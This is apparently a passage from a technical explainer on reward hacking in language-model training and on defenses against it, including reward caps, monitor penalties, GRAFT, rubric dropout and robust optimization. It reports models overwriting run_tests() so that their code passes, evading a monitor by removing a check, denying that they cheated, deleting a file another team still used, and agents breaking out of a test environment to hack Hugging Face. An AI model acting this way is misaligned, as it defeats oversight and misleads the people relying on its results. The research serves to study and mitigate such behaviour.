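Eventually, almost every response contains the trigger and passes. All the advantages are then zero, so learning stops and performance plateaus before the model has mastered the task.

A verifier's error rate at the start of training can be a misleading guide to the results. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, on either side, and training levelled off. Halving the range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were too high or only if they were too low, reduced its initial errors but led to worse results, probably because the model learned to miss in one direction.

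When one step in ten used an exact verifier, the runs that had previously levelled off kept improving, though more slowly. The "python" run needed an exact verifier on every second step to avoid collapse. The models mostly kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every response passes the faulty verifier, the steps that use it no longer change the policy, so the model learns only from the exact steps.

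### Improvement under random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent set of problems.

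Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues think PPO-style ratio clipping amplifies behaviors the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Others suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group argues that ratio clipping is too weak to explain the gains, and that strong models from other families can improve this way too.

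Training this model with correct rewards improves its score by only 7.7 points more than training it with random rewards. Someone who compared a clean run with a noisy one could easily conclude that the algorithm tolerates noise well, when most of the improvement did not depend on the reward. The problem is widespread, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

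A run with purely random rewards shows how much of the improvement depends on the reward. Two of the experiments above include an equivalent run. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points at $J = 0$, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half of the questions. So the models that improved despite the noise in those experiments were learning from the verifier.

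## Exploits that bounded rewards leave in place

Suppose a coding agent can exploit a flaw in the checker, solve the problem honestly or fail. A faulty proxy reward gives these outcomes 10, 6 and 1, although the designer values only the honest solution. The table shows the effect of capping the reward.

| Cap | Exploit | Honest success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
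| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A cap at 8 still gives the exploit a higher reward than honest success. A cap at 5 gives them the same reward, so the agent learns whichever it finds more easily. A cap below 1 removes all the information in the reward. No cap can rank honest success above the exploit, because a cap changes the ranking of outcomes only by creating ties. Rounding has the same limitation, and a sigmoid leaves the ranking unchanged.

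A bound limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence, though small rewards can still add up over many steps. But it doesn't determine which behaviour earns that reward.

### Ties and unreliable exploits

When two outcomes earn the same reward, training favors the one the policy already produces more often. Suppose the policy starts by exploiting the checker 20% of the time, solving the problem 10% of the time and failing otherwise. If the exploit and honest success both earn the capped reward of 5 and failure earns 1, the average reward is 2.2, so the exploit and honest success each have an advantage of 2.8. In a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per outcome, the expected update to each parameter is the outcome's probability times its advantage. That gives 0.56 for the exploit and 0.28 for honest success, so the exploit's lead grows. A KL penalty resists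 this drift, because the best policy under the penalty keeps tied outcomes in the same ratio as the starting model.

A cap can do more against an exploit that often fails. An exploit that earns 10 when it works, which is 60% of the time, and 1 when it fails has an average reward of 6.4. That is more than an honest method that always earns 6. With rewards capped at 8, the exploit's average falls to 5.2, below the honest method's. A cap can therefore change which behaviour has the higher average reward when outcomes are uncertain, even though it can't reverse the order of any two individual outcomes.

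With the reward capped at 5, the behaviour that succeeds more often earns a higher average reward. This favours exploits on hard problems. If the honest method works only half the time, it averages 3, while the exploit averages 3.4.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues also compare behaviours by their average rewards. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

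$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

In the cleaning robot example, a proxy that ignored the kitchen was safe only because the robot either always cleaned a given room or never did. Suppose the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, it earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

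The main theorem shows that this problem is almost unavoidable. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. The sets that meet this condition include the set of all policies, the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best, and the set of almost deterministic policies.

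The proof relies on the expected total being linear in how often the policy takes each action:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If we plot policies by these counts, policies with the same total proxy reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces, and so do policies with the same total true reward. Unless the two sets of surfaces are parallel, some direction raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and an open set always has room for a small step in that direction.

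Clipping therefore usually makes even an accurate reward hackable. Suppose the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and clipping caps each at 1. This capped proxy is unhackable if the robot can't act at random, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen were worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy would wrongly favour cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone. If the robot can act at random, the proxy is hackable even at the original values. Clipping also can't make a faulty proxy unhackable over all policies unless the clipped version ranks every policy correctly or becomes constant.

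However, the theorem doesn't show that training on a clipped reward will go wrong. A training run visits only a limited sequence of policies, and Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently. Their definition of hackability also counts policies that training would almost never find, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, and they cite experiments in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

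### Overwriting the tests

In programming tasks with pass/fail rewards, exploits and honest solutions usually already earn the same reward. A program that solves the problem earns 1, and so does a program that replaces the tests.

In one study, researchers trained the language model Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The environment graded each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, which the prompt mentioned by name. If the model's code defined its own `run_tests()`, it overwrote the real tests. Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in only 0.09% of responses. In every GRPO training run without an intervention, it learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps.

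After 200 steps, the models passed 79% of evaluation problems by overwriting the tests, without a correct solution. On another 14%, they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The evaluation used varied function names, so the models had not just memorised one name. In some runs, correct solutions became rarer late in training, since a correct solution adds no reward once the tests always pass.

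The table compares several interventions, with three runs for each method:

| Training | Responses that hacked |
|---|---|
| Loophole closed | about 0% |
| Loophole open, no intervention | 79% |
| Penalty, exact monitor | about 0% |
| Flagged responses left out, exact monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalty, monitor with 90% accuracy | 15% |
| Penalty, probe with about 80% accuracy | 0% |

The penalty cancelled the reward for passing the tests, so a detected hack earned no more than a failure. It used information that the tests didn't provide to separate hacks from real solutions, which had earned the same reward. Leaving out flagged responses worked slightly less well, because correct solutions that also overwrote the tests still earned the full reward, and overwriting gradually spread.

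The probe was a classifier that read the model's internal activations. It did better than the more accurate monitor, perhaps because it detected early signs of hacking, whereas the other monitor's errors were artificial label flips. The accuracy of a language model judge fell from 67% on held-out examples to about 50% during training. Inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt that encourages hacking during training and removes it afterwards, gave modest and inconsistent protection.

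### Confining an exploit to removable parameters

A penalty teaches the policy to avoid detection by the monitor, which may not be the same as avoiding hacks. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and the function that tested it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, removing the check that each number was used once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

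The monitor detected only tests that always passed. When the researchers penalised these, the models stopped writing them but removed the number check in about 26% of responses. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and changes which parameters learn from it. It works like this:

1. Engineers add two sets of parameters to the model, called "retain" and "forget", and freeze the original ones.
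2. The model answers with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor flags a response, the update changes only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise it changes both sets.
4. Alongside this, the model trains with only the retain set on a separate task without the loophole.
5. After training, engineers remove the forget set.

With both sets on, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of responses. Removing the forget set reduced all forms of hacking to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle without loopholes, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without the separate treatment of flagged responses, the hack rate was about 22%.

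The undetectable hacks never became common in these runs. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning reward from detectable hacks has little to gain from others. Equal rewards for successful hacks help keep the undetectable ones uncommon, because switching from one successful hack to another earns nothing extra.

In another experiment, Qwen3-32B learned by imitating recorded coding sessions, without reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and GRAFT received labels for only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model did roughly 30% of the time. This was a single run on 99 test tasks, and without that prompt most methods had hack rates below about 5%.

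The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors with deliberately chosen blind spots and environments where penalties were known to fail. Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the forget set. A model that hacks on every attempt also has no legitimate solutions to learn from. In tests with a much smaller model, leaving out the fourth step reduced intended-task performance to near zero in two of six toy tasks.

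A cap would help in one of those toy tasks. The model earned 1 for a correct answer to a simple question and 0.1 for each of four words such as "indeed". Capping the total reward at 1 would remove the bonus from correct answers, though wrong answers would still earn it. A cap therefore works better against an exploit that adds reward to a genuine success than against one that earns reward without success.

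### Scoring different criteria at each step

Some rewards come from a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge marks as satisfied or not. The reward is the weighted share of satisfied criteria, so it always lies between 0 and 1, but a model can still learn shortcuts that satisfy the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at every training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

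They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. A stronger judge, which played no part in training, graded the models on separate benchmarks. These are its average scores for the largest model over steps 400 to 600, in per cent:

| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

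Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half of the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so an engineer who stopped training at the right time would gain little from dropout.

One possible reason is that dropout makes the reward for a narrow shortcut noisier but doesn't remove its average benefit. Suppose one response gets an advantage of 1 from a single criterion, and another gets 0.2 from each of five criteria. If the method drops each criterion half the time, both have an average advantage of 0.5 before normalisation, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.22 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

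The choice of criteria to drop also matters. If three criteria measure the same thing, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block with the same probability removes all three half the time, which improved the results further. Dropping 60% of the criteria independently did slightly worse on the medical questions than dropping none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

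### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, need neither a monitor nor a rubric, but they do need a reference policy. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation $r$ with the proxy over the situations this policy encounters. The new policy then trains to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. The objective works out, apart from constants, as

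$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[z]^2},$$

where $z$ is the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's.

In the three-outcome example, suppose the reference policy exploits the checker 1% of the time, solves the problem 49% of the time and fails the other 50%. After rescaling, the proxy reward is 2.51 for always exploiting and 0.96 for always solving the problem. If the true reward is 1 for honest success and 0 otherwise, its correlation with the proxy is 0.94. The objective is then 0.78 for honest success and −0.98 for the exploit. Unlike a cap, it reverses the proxy's ranking, because it also depends on how rarely the reference policy exploits the checker.

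That protection depends on a good reference policy. If the reference policy exploited the checker half the time and split the rest equally between solving and failing, the correlation would be −0.12 and the method's assumption would no longer hold.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and training from human feedback. It achieved higher worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy, and its true rewards were competitive. The higher worst-case rewards are partly to be expected, since the method trains on the worst case directly.

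Nobody has a principled way to choose $r$ when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values and used between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the task. The correlation also doesn't cover situations that the reference policy never visits, where new exploits are especially likely to appear. Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories with such situations from the reward comparisons and reported separately how often they occurred.

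### Exploit rates in current frontier models

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks. The evaluation behind this finding is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI safety company Gray Swan. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

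InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted as cheating any attempt to break the rules or go beyond the scope of the task, such as searching the internet for the answer. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 such attempts in 475 tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.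 The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 older models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%.

The three tests use different tasks and definitions, so their figures don't show whether models are improving over time. The figures also come from finished models and don't reveal how the developers shaped the training rewards. Serious cases can still occur when the average is low. InternetUA reports that in July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

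After its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It is now trying to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. In the three-outcome example, fixing the checker would, unlike any cap, lower the exploit's score from 10 to 1 while leaving honest success at 6.
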